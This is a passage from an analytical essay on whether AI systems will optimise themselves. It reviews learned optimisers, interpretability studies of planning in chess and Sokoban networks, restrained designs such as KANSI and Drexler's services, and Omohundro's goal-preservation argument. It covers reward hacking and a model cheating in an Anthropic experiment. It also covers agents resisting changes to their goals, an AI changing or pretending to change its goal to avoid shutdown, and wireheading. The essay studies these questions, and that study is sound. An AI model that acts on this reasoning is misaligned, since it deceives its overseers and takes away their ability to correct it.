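Another commenter was quite confident that subsystems would become smarter than the top level, but didn't expect them to stumble on any simple core. This commenter pictured a pile of hacks with no short and complete description, which would win because it was much better at making rapid, iterative improvements to AI algorithms. It might even "hack itself to death" because it lacked good reasoning at the top level. On this view, the subsystem becomes powerful by optimising itself, whereas in the usual argument an agent that is already powerful discovers reasons to improve itself. MIRI's theoretical work would then be less useful,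 because a theory of ideal reasoning would not help anyone understand a pile of hacks. The commenter offered no evidence beyond an expectation that systems that learn how to learn will work.

### How random would the goal be?

Cotton-Barratt was undecided about step 4. He thought selection in training should push a subsystem's goal towards something reasonable, but the example of Solomonoff induction had made him less sure. The reply was that selection may constrain the goal very little, because agents with very different final goals adopt the same intermediate strategies.

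Ngo gives the example of an AI that is rewarded whenever it solves a mathematics problem and never has a chance to seize more computers during training. It might acquire the goal of getting problems solved by any means, or the goal of solving them by thinking. Both goals earn the same score in training, and the AI's behaviour would reveal the difference only once it could seize more computers. Calling the resulting goal "random" would be an overstatement, because training in this example rules out an AI that ignores mathematics, although it leaves open which of the remaining goals the AI has.

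Cotton-Barratt thought catastrophe quite likely if the systems were extremely powerful, and less likely if they were only modestly powerful. Someone replied that being capable of a pivotal act already implies extreme power. He saw some merit in this, but said that stabilising acts might become possible before destructive ones. He added that there might instead be many systems with different goals, none of them ever capable of a pivotal act alone, and he thought it unclear that these would necessarily cause a catastrophe.

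### Learned optimisers

The 2017 discussion never defined what would count as consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplies a definition by calling a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained model that does this is a learned optimiser, or "mesa-optimiser".

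Whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on what happens inside it, so a bottle cap isn't one, however reliably it keeps water in. A learned optimiser is the network itself running a certain kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it.

The objective a system learns can differ from the one its trainers used. Suppose trainers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and would score the same in either case. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the door.

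Hubinger and colleagues also ask when training would favour a learned optimiser, and model the effect of varied tasks. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N different situations, each of which needs its own strategy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a model that can do x bits of searching for itself, and training spreads the remainder evenly over the situations. The best x is the one that maximises

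(P − f(x))/N + x.

In the toy model in "Risks from Learned Optimization", training can apply P bits of optimisation in total. Producing a model whose own search supplies x bits in every situation uses f(x) of them, and the rest are divided equally among N situations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and the model's own search supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits that each situation receives. With 40 situations, the best x is 20, and the search supplies 20 of 35 bits. More situations therefore favour training a searcher over a collection of habits. The toy model assumes that the optimisation needed to produce a searcher does not depend on N.

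Pressure for simplicity also favours goal-directed reasoning. The list of turns through one long maze is longer than a general method for solving mazes, so a training procedure that favours short programs might produce a maze-solver even if it only ever used one maze. Large models and models with memory have more room for a search algorithm. Tasks that involve predicting people may also encourage goal-directed reasoning, because people plan, and a system that can model planning may be able to use the same machinery to make its own plans.

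Other conditions make learned optimisers less likely. Simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe don't need search, and a penalty on running time favours stored heuristics over it. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until mostly complete. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought that most models of the time would rely on tuned heuristics, since developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it.

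Ngo called the definition a promising start but questioned whether anyone could say what a system "explicitly represents", even for a human brain. He also objected that the definition doesn't separate goal-directed planners from simple searchers such as gradient descent. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in a footnote. They worry about systems that push towards a coherent but unsafe goal, but are unsure whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that.

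### Looking for plans inside game-playing networks

Researchers used to have few ways to check whether a trained network was searching for anything. They can now use games to check, because a planned move refers to a specific place on the board.

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela's network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, and it keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 chess puzzles, they selected 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not, since these were more likely to require thinking ahead. On each puzzle, they replaced the values for one square in one layer with values from a slightly altered position. The values for the square where the player's *next* move would land were unusually important for choosing the current move. Replacing them in one of the later middle layers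 lowered the network's probability for the correct move by an amount equivalent to a fall from 50% to 13%.

They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the current move. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, had a large effect in more than 10% of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from a network's internal values, and it identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

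This is good evidence of look-ahead, but a search compares several lines of play rather than just following one. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found signs that the same network represents moves up to the seventh in a sequence, counting both players' moves, though the probe's accuracy at that depth was low. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Interfering with the squares that mattered for one line often led the network to choose the other, as one would expect if it were comparing both.

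A plan inside a network does not necessarily control what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the chess network Leela's unfinished calculations at each layer into a choice of move. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final layer replaced it. They collected 8,648 such cases in which the network confidently played the rest of the winning line once someone had made the right moves for it. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed look-ahead working normally in these positions.

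The later layers seemed to favour safe play over sacrifices and attacks. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had lost. In 99.4% of these positions, the search that generates Leela's training targets would have favoured the winning move, so the training objective was not the cause. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a network can solve a problem internally and still give the wrong answer. For Taylor's argument, this means that finding consequentialist reasoning in a subsystem does not establish that the reasoning controls what the system does. Developers who judge a system by its behaviour could also be misled, since the system may be able to plan long before anyone sees it do so.

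A study of Sokoban comes closer to showing search. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level impossible to finish. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that had learned by trial and error. Its designers had given it neither a model of the game's rules nor a planning routine, although its network runs through three rounds of calculation before each move. (Krueger, who doubted that intelligence brings consequentialism with it, is one of the co-authors.)

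The researchers would call the agent a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe had only 160 parameters and received the network's activations for a single square, yet these probes predicted far more accurately than probes given the board itself. Together, their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

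The agent also revised its paths as it calculated. In one level it started with an obvious route, dropped that route when it proved impossible, and built a longer one. It tended to extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, which resembles bidirectional search. The researchers could steer the agent by altering the plans inside the network. During training, the plans appeared around when the agent began to benefit from extra time to calculate.

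This agent plans in the ordinary sense of the word, and nobody designed it to. It may not meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because an agent can satisfy the three requirements without an explicit objective. Its plans are also limited to moving boxes within one level of a game. Neither Sokoban nor chess gives a network any way to change its own code or training, so these experiments could not have detected self-optimisation even if the networks had been capable of it.

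Language models are harder to study in this way, because a planned sentence can't be mapped onto the squares of a board. Amodei writes that Anthropic's researchers have traced the circuits in its Claude models that produce rhymes, and those that work out the capital of the state containing Dallas. Rhyme is a good place to look for planning, because a writer who chooses the last word of a line first can build the rest of the line towards it. Answering the question about Dallas takes two steps of reasoning, but it doesn't involve choosing an action for its results.

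Newer models may also plan in the text they write before they answer. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned through trial and error to notice and correct mistakes in its own reasoning. Sandmann and colleagues describe such models as guiding a search through possible chains of thought, and training then builds the successful chains back into the model. These models do much more computation when they run than earlier ones did, and developers train them on very varied tasks. According to the 2019 analysis, both changes favour learned optimisers.

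### Amodei's objection

Many arguments about self-optimisation assume that trained models learn to plan and that their planning serves one stable goal. Amodei thinks experience with real models counts against the second assumption. He is responding to the claim that training on many different tasks will inevitably teach an AI to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. The argument for convergent self-improvement has the same form.

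He thinks the hidden assumption is that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it in a clean, consequentialist way. Anthropic's research suggests to him that they are psychologically much more complex. They pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and characters, or "personas", from the human writing that developers first train them on. He says later training is believed to select among these personas more than it gives the model a new goal. It can also teach a model *how* to do a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every method from the desired result.

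In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards behaved destructively in other ways too. Amodei's explanation is that it had come to see itself as a bad person. When the researchers changed the instructions to invite cheating, the wider bad behaviour stopped. A model whose only goal was a high score would have had no reason to respond like this. The result fits Amodei's account well, though he is describing his own company's model and the self-image explanation is an interpretation.

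If he is right, two premises of the case for self-optimisation are weaker. A model with many motivations may have no single goal that changing its code would serve, and a model that has learned acceptable ways of working may not modify itself even when it can see that doing so would help. He still accepts a more moderate worry, that some of the strange behaviour that training produces will be coherent, persistent and destructive, and he notes that models become more coherent over long periods as they learn to complete longer tasks. A model might also seek power because it has a power-hungry character, without calculating that power would be useful.

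One critic replied in an online discussion that Amodei was drawing conclusions about powerful agents from systems that are not yet very powerful. The critic argued that economics, biology and computer security provide evidence that pursuing power and resources works, and that the personality of the latest Claude has no bearing on this. In the critic's view, an AI without such tendencies would not be powerful enough for what people want from it. Even if it were, someone else could build a more powerful AI that had these tendencies, probably with less effort.

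A defender of Amodei's position compared two programming agents. One searches for the actions that would maximise the probability that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world is among them. The other has learned to do the kinds of things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over the world and still not act on it, because training never shaped it to maximise that probability. Ngo has made a similar point about people. Someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make it slightly more certain that one arrives, but hardly anybody thinks that way.

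The defender admitted that humans use both habit and look-ahead. Experts often see the right move immediately, but people could not have reached the Moon by habit alone. Leela's network also uses both, and in the positions that Sandmann and colleagues collected, habit overrode look-ahead. Those positions were failures, and an engine that followed its look-ahead in them would win more games. Developers who want stronger systems therefore have a reason to train out such overrides, which gives the critic's argument some support.

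The critic replied to the example of the two programming agents that it makes no difference whether particular AIs are naturally consequentialist, or how long they might remain non-consequentialist under current training methods. This makes the claim harder to test, because no observation of present models could count against it. It also shifts the argument away from what training produces by itself. If somebody builds the dangerous system because restrained systems are weaker, then the important quantity is how much weaker they are, and neither side had an estimate of it.

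## Could a very powerful AI be built without self-modification?

If restrained AIs are much weaker than unrestrained ones, somebody will have a reason to build the unrestrained kind. Theorists have proposed several ways to build very powerful AI without an agent that rewrites itself, but critics have asked whether less cautious rivals would overtake anyone who tried them.

### The KANSI scenario

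Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes a scenario in which the first AI able to perform a pivotal act is a KANSI system that gets its power from hardware. In its example, developers run something akin to deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computing cluster, and the resulting AI can work out how proteins fold and build nanotechnology.

For an AI to count as "known-algorithm", people need more than access to its source code. In the example, they continuously monitor the AI's processes and the problems it is trying to solve, which requires understanding how it represents those problems. A "non-self-improving" AI does not extensively change its own reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Bagiński add that it must not create other agents.

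An AI that does not modify itself may still learn. In the transcript of a strategy discussion (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky said he was content for a safe design to include a vision system that used a well-understood learning algorithm, kept its learned parameters separate from that algorithm, and made no decisions about what to do. He was much more nervous about learning that steered the AI's own thinking. He called each self-modification "a potentially critical failure" because a change to the code might permanently distort the system, whereas learning within a fixed algorithm can change only what the algorithm allows.

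Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that minds are so fragile. He argued that no single part of the brain makes its decisions alone, and that the brain keeps working if it loses a part. He thought that a system which blindly trusted whatever had worked the last 10,000 times would simply perform badly. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are what worked the last million times, and that they "break all the time". Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, objected more narrowly that an AI with an opaque vision module might understand that module's limitations, so the module need not make the AI dangerous.

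One of Yudkowsky's remarks in that discussion counts against KANSI. He was mostly untroubled by the learning algorithms of the time, but said he would be much more worried about the same algorithms on "a moon-sized computer". KANSI similarly gets its power by running known algorithms on far more hardware. With enough computation, a learning algorithm may find strategies its designers never considered, so experience with it at a small scale may be a poor guide to how it behaves at a large one.

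According to Arbital, the scenario should simplify several safety problems. One is reflective stability, or whether an agent that can change itself would keep its present goals and ways of reasoning. Another is ontology identification, or finding the parts of an AI's model of the world that correspond to things people care about. This is easier if the AI doesn't keep redesigning its model. Limits on dangerous abilities would also be easier to maintain. Developers would still have to give the AI a safe goal, and its supervisors would still have to recognise dangerous plans.

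According to the article, intending to build such a system is not enough. People cannot rewrite their brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently from the way their brains do it, so they built calculators. An AI that would prefer to reason differently might find similar substitutes in its surroundings. Its supervisors would have to watch for this constantly and might still miss some cases. Developers would therefore need some theory of reflective stability even for KANSI, to limit the gap between how the AI reasons and how it would prefer to reason.

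### Closing both routes at once

Yudkowsky and Bagiński describe two routes to a highly optimised agent, and a KANSI project has to block both. If developers use a massive search to produce an agent whose reasoning nobody understands, they can prevent self-improvement by locking it so that it can't change itself, but outside optimisation has already produced the kind of agent they wanted to avoid. If they instead assemble an agent from textbook algorithms and it writes itself a better planner, self-modification produces the same kind of agent.

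Avoiding self-modification can make goal-directed internal optimisation harder to avoid, and vice versa. Developers who forgo self-improvement will want to make up for the lost ability, most obviously through heavier training, which produces more reasoning that they don't understand. If they keep to simple algorithms instead, the AI has more to gain from improving on them. A very large computer reduces both pressures, provided that simple algorithms become powerful enough on it.

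### What restraint costs

Arbital concedes that nobody knows whether a KANSI system could be the first to reach a pivotal level of ability. The answer depends on how much an AI can gain by modifying itself, and at what stage. A reasonable amount of effort and coordination might be enough to keep a restrained project in front if the gains are small or come late, but it would not be enough if they are large and come early. MIRI gave this uncertainty as one reason for not limiting its research to KANSI designs.

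Suppose a KANSI project compensates for its lack of self-modification by having 20 times as much computing power as its nearest rival. The rival's AI redesigns its own algorithms so that they need half as much computation every six months. The rival catches up after 6 × log₂ 20 months, or about 26 months. If the KANSI project then multiplied its computing power by ten, it would gain only another 20 months. These rates are invented, but whenever the rival improves exponentially, multiplying the hardware by a given factor adds only a fixed delay.

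One critic, commenting on Arbital's article, grouped KANSI with other plans to build inefficient AI and then coordinate to avoid the pressure to use something better. The critic thought such plans were doomed unless the world became convinced that the situation was extraordinarily dire. A defender replied with a much narrower claim, that KANSI matters only if powerful AI becomes possible at a point where a project loses little by refusing improvements that nobody understands. A large organisation with a realistic lead in algorithms could then stay ahead of a medium-sized rival with fewer resources.

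The critic also saw no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems doing AI research. An AI that designs new systems against its developers' wishes is already out of their control, so its ability to design them seems to add little to the danger. The critic could make sense of the distinction only by assuming very fast progress. In that case, a cautious project might suppress all its outside competitors, but its own AI might then create a new competitor inside the project, which would become powerful before anyone could respond. The defender agreed that this was the kind of scenario to worry about.

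### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) describes how AI could improve rapidly without an agent that improves itself. He models AI as a growing collection of services that perform different tasks, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. AI research also consists of tasks, so AI systems can take over more and more of it, including the development of new services. Improvement then becomes recursive, but the work is distributed across many specialised systems and people. This process produces agents among other things, but doesn't need an agent to direct it.

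Drexler also argues that any technique that would let an agent improve itself would first speed up ordinary research and development, because nothing about the technique is specific to agents. For example, if a program can find better training methods, a laboratory can immediately use those methods on all its models, without building an agent that applies them to itself. By the time anyone could build a strongly self-modifying agent, the world would probably already have superintelligent services, so the agent would add little.

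This is a looser arrangement than KANSI. Drexler accepts that deep learning is opaque and may remain so, and proposes controlling AI at the boundaries between services. For example, developers can restrict the information and resources each service receives even if they can't follow its calculations. He also allows AI to improve AI, since a service that develops other services is building successors in the sense used here. He denies only that this has to happen inside a single agent that chooses the improvements for its own purposes.

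One objection to this account is that people would slow the process down, so somebody would gain a competitive advantage by removing them. Drexler replies that people can guide and monitor research without taking part in its central loop. AI systems might run thousands of experiments on new training methods while people decided which lines of research to fund and examined the results. He thinks basic research of this kind can be fast and recursive without sacrificing safety, and he treats applications that act on the world as a separate concern. His reply is most convincing where mistakes stay inside the laboratory, which is harder to ensure when experiments involve capable agents with network access.

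Drexler warns that AI services could help people build dangerous agents or strengthen people who already intend harm. He also calls for further study of when agent-like behaviour might emerge from a system of services. Even if services make self-modifying agents unnecessary, they also make such agents easier to build, and somebody may still want one.

### People as planners and AI as a tool

A more cautious approach is to leave all long-range reasoning to people and use AI only for limited tasks. An engineer might ask one system to predict how a material behaves and another to check a proof, and then decide alone what to build. These systems would have no plans of their own that self-improvement could advance.

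Taylor worries that such a team would be much less effective than a capable AI working alone. Drexler's view of competition partly reduces the force of this worry, because he sees little incentive to transfer strategic decisions to AI systems. A company that spends a day deciding which drug to develop loses almost nothing if the research then takes a year. However, someone defending against computer attacks may lose within seconds if they have to approve every response. The disadvantage of keeping people in charge therefore depends on how often a task requires a new decision, and some of the tasks where speed matters most are also dangerous.

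Another answer is that the tools would only have to be strong enough for one pivotal task, as long as they got there before anyone built an unrestrained rival. One participant in the debate between MIRI and Christiano wanted developers to build the least capable AI that could stabilise the world's strategic situation, and then use the extra time to decide what to do next.

### Would anyone install self-modification?

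All these proposals assume that developers can tell when a system is modifying itself. In 2018 a discussion of Alex Zhu's idea of "zero-shot reasoning" showed how differently people who worked on AI safety understood the term.

Zhu used "zero-shot reasoning" to mean getting something right on the first try, however new or complicated it is. Mathematicians can come close to this, because software can check every step of a proof. He doubted that the first general AIs would need it, but thought it very unlikely that recursive self-improvement would be safe without it. Careful thought alone leaves blind spots. Suppose a plan has 20 parts that all have to work, and its author gives each a 99.9% chance. The plan seems to have a 98% chance of success (0.999²⁰). If the author has overlooked problems that reduce three of the parts to 80%, the true chance is about 50% (0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³).

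He also expected people to build self-improving AI eventually, because keeping people in the loop would slow improvement, so there would always be an incentive to remove them. He gave only about a 10% chance that humanity could build a flourishing society that refrained from building self-improving AI and stayed stable for a billion years. A design without self-modification that is competitive today has to stay competitive for as long as anyone else can build a self-improving one.

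Rohin Shah, who had doubted that intelligence leads to goal-directedness, thought Zhu's argument assumed an AI with an explicit utility function, which a faulty change might replace with a different one. He expected real systems to fail less dramatically. Most bad changes would make an AI worse at its work, so it could notice and undo them. He gave the example of OpenAI Five, which played the video game *Dota 2* well even though a bug had penalised its players for reaching level 25. An AI could also try each change on a copy of itself before adopting it.

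Another commenter asked about changes to the process that judges changes. Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could alter its own rules. It sometimes gave itself the equivalent of cancer, and Lenat had to notice that it had stopped working and restart it. The commenter also worried that an AI might contain two errors that cancel each other out and correct only one. Shah replied that the problem would show up immediately and that the AI could restore the old version or find the other error.

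They then discovered that they were picturing different things. Shah thought the commenter was imagining researchers who install a routine through which an AI can rewrite its source code as it likes. He himself expected researchers to give self-modification little thought. They would build an AI that can do general tasks, and one of those tasks could be improving the AI. The commenter answered that unchecked modification was already standard practice, since nobody checks the changes that gradient descent makes to a network's parameters, and asked how Shah would classify meta-learning. (In meta-learning, developers train a system on many tasks so that it learns to pick up new ones quickly.)

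Shah counted neither as self-modification, because the system doesn't choose its training data or when to train. He thought it might qualify if it learned to make those choices itself. His test matches the definition used here. In a comment on Arbital's article, a reader described an agent that keeps finding better features of its data and training itself on them. The reader thought this was not self-modification "in the classic sense". By Shah's test it may well be, if the agent has learned to choose what it trains on. The commenter's point about checks still holds, because an unexamined change can do damage whether or not the system chose it.

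Shah was pessimistic about any protocol for self-modification that researchers might install. If it was too lax, it would permit the disasters that Zhu and the commenter feared, and if it was too strict, the AI would never change. He expected a general reasoner to become able to modify itself once it understood its own parts, and to be cautious about doing so. The commenter thought that safe self-modification might require a complicated theory, and that an AI might not realise it needed one when it first became able to change itself. Each change could then look worthwhile even though the policy of making such changes led to disaster. Zhu had the same fear about sufficiently complex changes. Shah objected that they were imagining an AI much less sensible than a person, since a person would test a tool for self-modification before relying on it.

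If Shah is right about where the ability to self-improve comes from, developers cannot prevent self-improvement by leaving out a feature. They would have to keep the AI from understanding its own workings or from acting on that understanding.

### Christiano's chain of aligned systems

Christiano proposed letting AI systems help build their successors while keeping each one aligned. Taylor described Christiano's disagreement with MIRI as being about whether to align "messy" AI, the kind that gradient descent or brute-force search produces, or to develop AI based on principles like those of probability theory.

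In outline, a person first trains a system by thoroughly checking a small sample of its decisions. If the system makes one decision every second and a thorough check takes a day, a single person can check one decision in 86,400. This could work if the system can't tell which decisions the person will check and so has to behave well on all of them. The person then uses the trained system to help check a more capable one, which later helps check the next. Each system is a successor of the one before, and the person's ability to supervise is supposed to grow along with the systems.

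The plan depends on every step succeeding. A critic of KANSI argued, in the comments on Arbital's article, that if people can align one year's AI systems, using those systems in later research makes the next year's systems no harder to align. A defender of Yudkowsky's view thought it extremely probable that AI systems which design other AIs would "be helping out not at all" with alignment. The defender gave the example of Eurisko, which improved itself somewhat but did not help Lenat with any problem of control. The critic found this too strong, but admitted that while an experiment can show whether a new AI works better, checking whether it is aligned may require human judgement, which is slow and may fail once the AI is far beyond human ability.

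According to Taylor, MIRI's more fundamental concern, beyond the burden of supervision, was that developers wouldn't understand how the AI reasons. Training a neural network to predict whether mathematical statements are true, for example, doesn't explain how to reason about unproved mathematics, because whatever method the network learns is hidden inside it. Without understanding the reasoning, developers would have no good account of why the AI should be aligned. Christiano thought the details of good reasoning might be as messy as biology, and he took the success of deep learning as evidence that AI systems usually have to learn them.

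KANSI lies between these positions. Taylor noted that a KANSI system can contain messy components if developers severely restrict what those components can do. If Christiano is right that people can align messy AI in general, the restriction is unnecessary.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, was more pessimistic than either side and raised the competitiveness objection again. An aligned AI has to carry some representation of complex human values, or some way for people to control it, so he expected it to take more resources to design, maintain and secure than an AI with a simple goal. Christiano's approach could still help if Dai is right. Under this approach, researchers should look for an aligned version of each powerful technique until they find a fundamental reason why none exists. Such a reason would show them which compromises to consider and help persuade others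 that they need to coordinate. Dai doubted that researchers would find such a reason, because he expected the disadvantage to come from many small, untidy causes.

### Do large models fit the KANSI scenario?

Large models trained since 2023 match KANSI well in the source of their power, because developers run a training algorithm they understand on enormous numbers of chips. The defender on Arbital concluded that gradient descent, in the systems of the time, did not change the algorithm so much that people lost track of what was going on.

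That judgement is hard to extend to current models. The same defender wanted the AI's representations to be "reasonably transparent and known", so that people could monitor its thoughts. Researchers needed specially trained probes to find a single planned move inside a chess network, and language models are larger and have no board onto which researchers could map their plans. Current models also fail the conditions that Yudkowsky set for the vision system in MIRI's discussion. When a language model works as an agent, the parameters that store what it knows about the world also determine what it does.

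Language models come closer to being non-self-improving, because their parameters stay fixed in ordinary use and changing them takes a separate training run. But AI now writes part of the code for such runs, and by Shah's test the important change would come when a model also chose what its successor trains on and when it trains. Models already use the kind of substitute for self-modification that Arbital had in mind. A language model that is unreliable at long multiplication can write a short program to do it, much as people use calculators, and developers encourage this because it makes the model more useful.

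Current practice looks more like Drexler's account than like KANSI, because the models are opaque and both people and AI do the research that improves them. But it differs from Drexler's account in that developers put much of their effort into general models that can act as agents over long tasks, and use those same models in the research.

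## Does an agent that can change itself keep its goals?

An AI that can rewrite its planning methods can probably also rewrite its goal. If the goal stays the same through every edit, it will guide later, much more capable versions of the AI. If the goal drifts, careful design at the start may have little effect on what those versions do.

### Omohundro's argument

The best-known argument that the goal would survive comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). The paper uses "drives" for tendencies that sufficiently advanced AIs will have unless something counteracts them, and one of these is to protect their own utility functions. An agent that chooses actions by their predicted results has to judge a change of goal in the same way, using the goal it already has. A future version of the agent will work towards that goal if it shares it, but probably won't otherwise. *An AGI Modifying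 Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives the example of an AI that makes paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. The AI would judge the switch by which goal leads to more paperclips, and that is probably the old one.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent then actively works against its old goal. He expects self-modifying agents to study themselves in detail before they change anything, because even a slightly altered goal would do harm for the rest of an agent's existence. He also expects them to write their goals down explicitly, since future versions will modify themselves too and could easily lose a goal buried in complicated code.

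The same reasoning gives an agent grounds to resist changes that its owners want. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later version of the argument, gives the example of a chess robot that resists when someone tries to extend its utility function to checkers, because the change would lead it to play less chess.

Omohundro described cases in which an agent would change its own goal. If an agent's utility were the total time that its stored utility function equalled zero, it would do best to set the function to zero. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. An agent that wanted to deter attacks might give itself a real desire for revenge and let its enemies see it. He thought the first two cases unlikely in practice.

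### Three ways of judging a change

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent judges its future by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens with and without this assumption.

They describe an agent by its policy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. In their first model each action has two parts, (w, π′). The agent does w in the world and picks π′ as the policy that will choose its next action. If π′ is the policy it already has, nothing changes. In their second model the agent picks a new utility function u′ instead, and from the next step on it does whatever is best according to u′. It can make any change at any step. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy here, because a method for updating on experience, such as Q-learning,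 is itself a single fixed policy.

The agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step. Later utilities are discounted by a factor γ, as in Q-learning, so a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … is worth x₁ + γx₂ + γ²x₃ + …, which is at most 1/(1 − γ).

Their running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose that the agent plays one game per step, that a win is worth 1 and anything else 0, and that γ is 0.9. Suppose also that the agent plays as well as possible, which wins 60% of games. If it leaves its utility function alone, its expected total discounted utility is 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If it submits the command, it still plays the current game properly, but afterwards every move looks equally good to it, so it moves arbitrarily and wins only 5% of games.

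A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. It expects the altered function to give it 1 at every step, for a total of 10, so it submits the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that this change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. Measured by wins, however, its future is now worth only 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 1.05. In the worst case they describe, the agent would care only about surviving to keep getting its perfect score, and it might be hard to stop.

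An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later moves as if its present policy will still choose them. It expects 6 whether or not it submits the command. Because it is indifferent, it may make the change by accident, and it would then also end up with 1.05.

A *realistic* agent also judges by its current utility function, but it predicts what the altered version of itself would do. It compares 6 with 1.05 and leaves the command alone.

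Everitt and colleagues think that designers who overlook self-modification are likely to build a hedonistic or an ignorant agent. They associate hedonistic agents with reinforcement learning, and ignorant agents with designs that assume the agent is separate from its surroundings and can't be affected by its own actions.

For the realistic agent they prove that the original goal keeps its hold, provided that the agent's first policy is optimal. Let Q₁(h, a) be the value, by the original utility function, of taking action a after the history h. Then for any policy πₜ that the agent has adopted by step t,

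Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

The modified agent's choice is exactly as good as the one the original agent would have made. The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a policy that would respond badly to some observation. The agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability, so this flaw makes the policy's expected value lower than that of the original policy, and an optimal agent never adopts it. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that an optimal agent *can* choose not to modify itself. The newer proof shows that every optimal agent makes only harmless changes, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. A policy it adopts may still contain terrible instructions for situations that the agent will never reach.

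### What the proof assumes

Preserving a goal doesn't fix flaws in it. The chess agent's utility is the reward that the interface reports, so the theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program to make it report wins. Omohundro describes the same flaw in a robot whose goal is to maximise the number in its register of games won, because it can increase the number without playing. He proposes defining the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world, which assumes that designers know how to do this.

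Designers who discover such a mistake may be unable to correct it. A realistic agent will resist having its utility function changed, and it may also remove parts of its design that don't serve its original goal. If its designers meant its utility function to change as it learned more about human values, it has a reason to stop learning. If they made it occasionally try unpromising actions to discover errors in its model of the world, it has a reason to stop, because this exploration typically lowers its expected utility.

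The theorem also assumes that the world responds only to an agent's actions, not to its utility function. Miller and colleagues consider cases where other agents can at least partly observe the utility function and react to it. Suppose an AI wants only paperclips, and its programmers have a 90% chance of switching it off if they find that it still has this goal. If it changes its goal to give their wishes equal weight, the chance falls to 10%. If left on, the AI would make 1,000 paperclips with its present goal and 500 with the mixed one. Keeping its goal gives an expected 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 paperclips, and changing it gives 0.9 × 500 = 450, so the AI should change its goal to get more paperclips.

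A promise to respect the programmers' wishes would not be enough, because an AI that still wanted only paperclips would break it once it no longer feared the programmers, and they would probably realise this. The AI could pretend to have changed, but only if it expected to fool them. Miller and colleagues add that an AI far more powerful than everyone else does not need such bargains. But in very fierce competition, AIs might each trade away almost all of their original goals and end up with nearly the same utility function.

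The most important assumption is perfect rationality. An agent that already acts optimally can't get better results from a better planner, so it lacks the usual reason for self-improvement, although it might save some computing time. An AI that rewrites its planner does so because the planner is imperfect, and it has to use that same planner to judge the rewrite. The new version may be smarter than the current one, which makes it hard for the current one to trust.

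### How small errors grow

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines four kinds of imperfection in a realistic agent. Only one, imperfect optimisation, leads to losses that grow over time.

They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose choices fall short of the best available by at most ε. If it can't modify itself and meets this standard in every situation, it never falls further behind. If it can modify itself, its expected loss, as measured at step t, can be as high as about

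min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

This grows exponentially until the agent has lost everything there was to lose.

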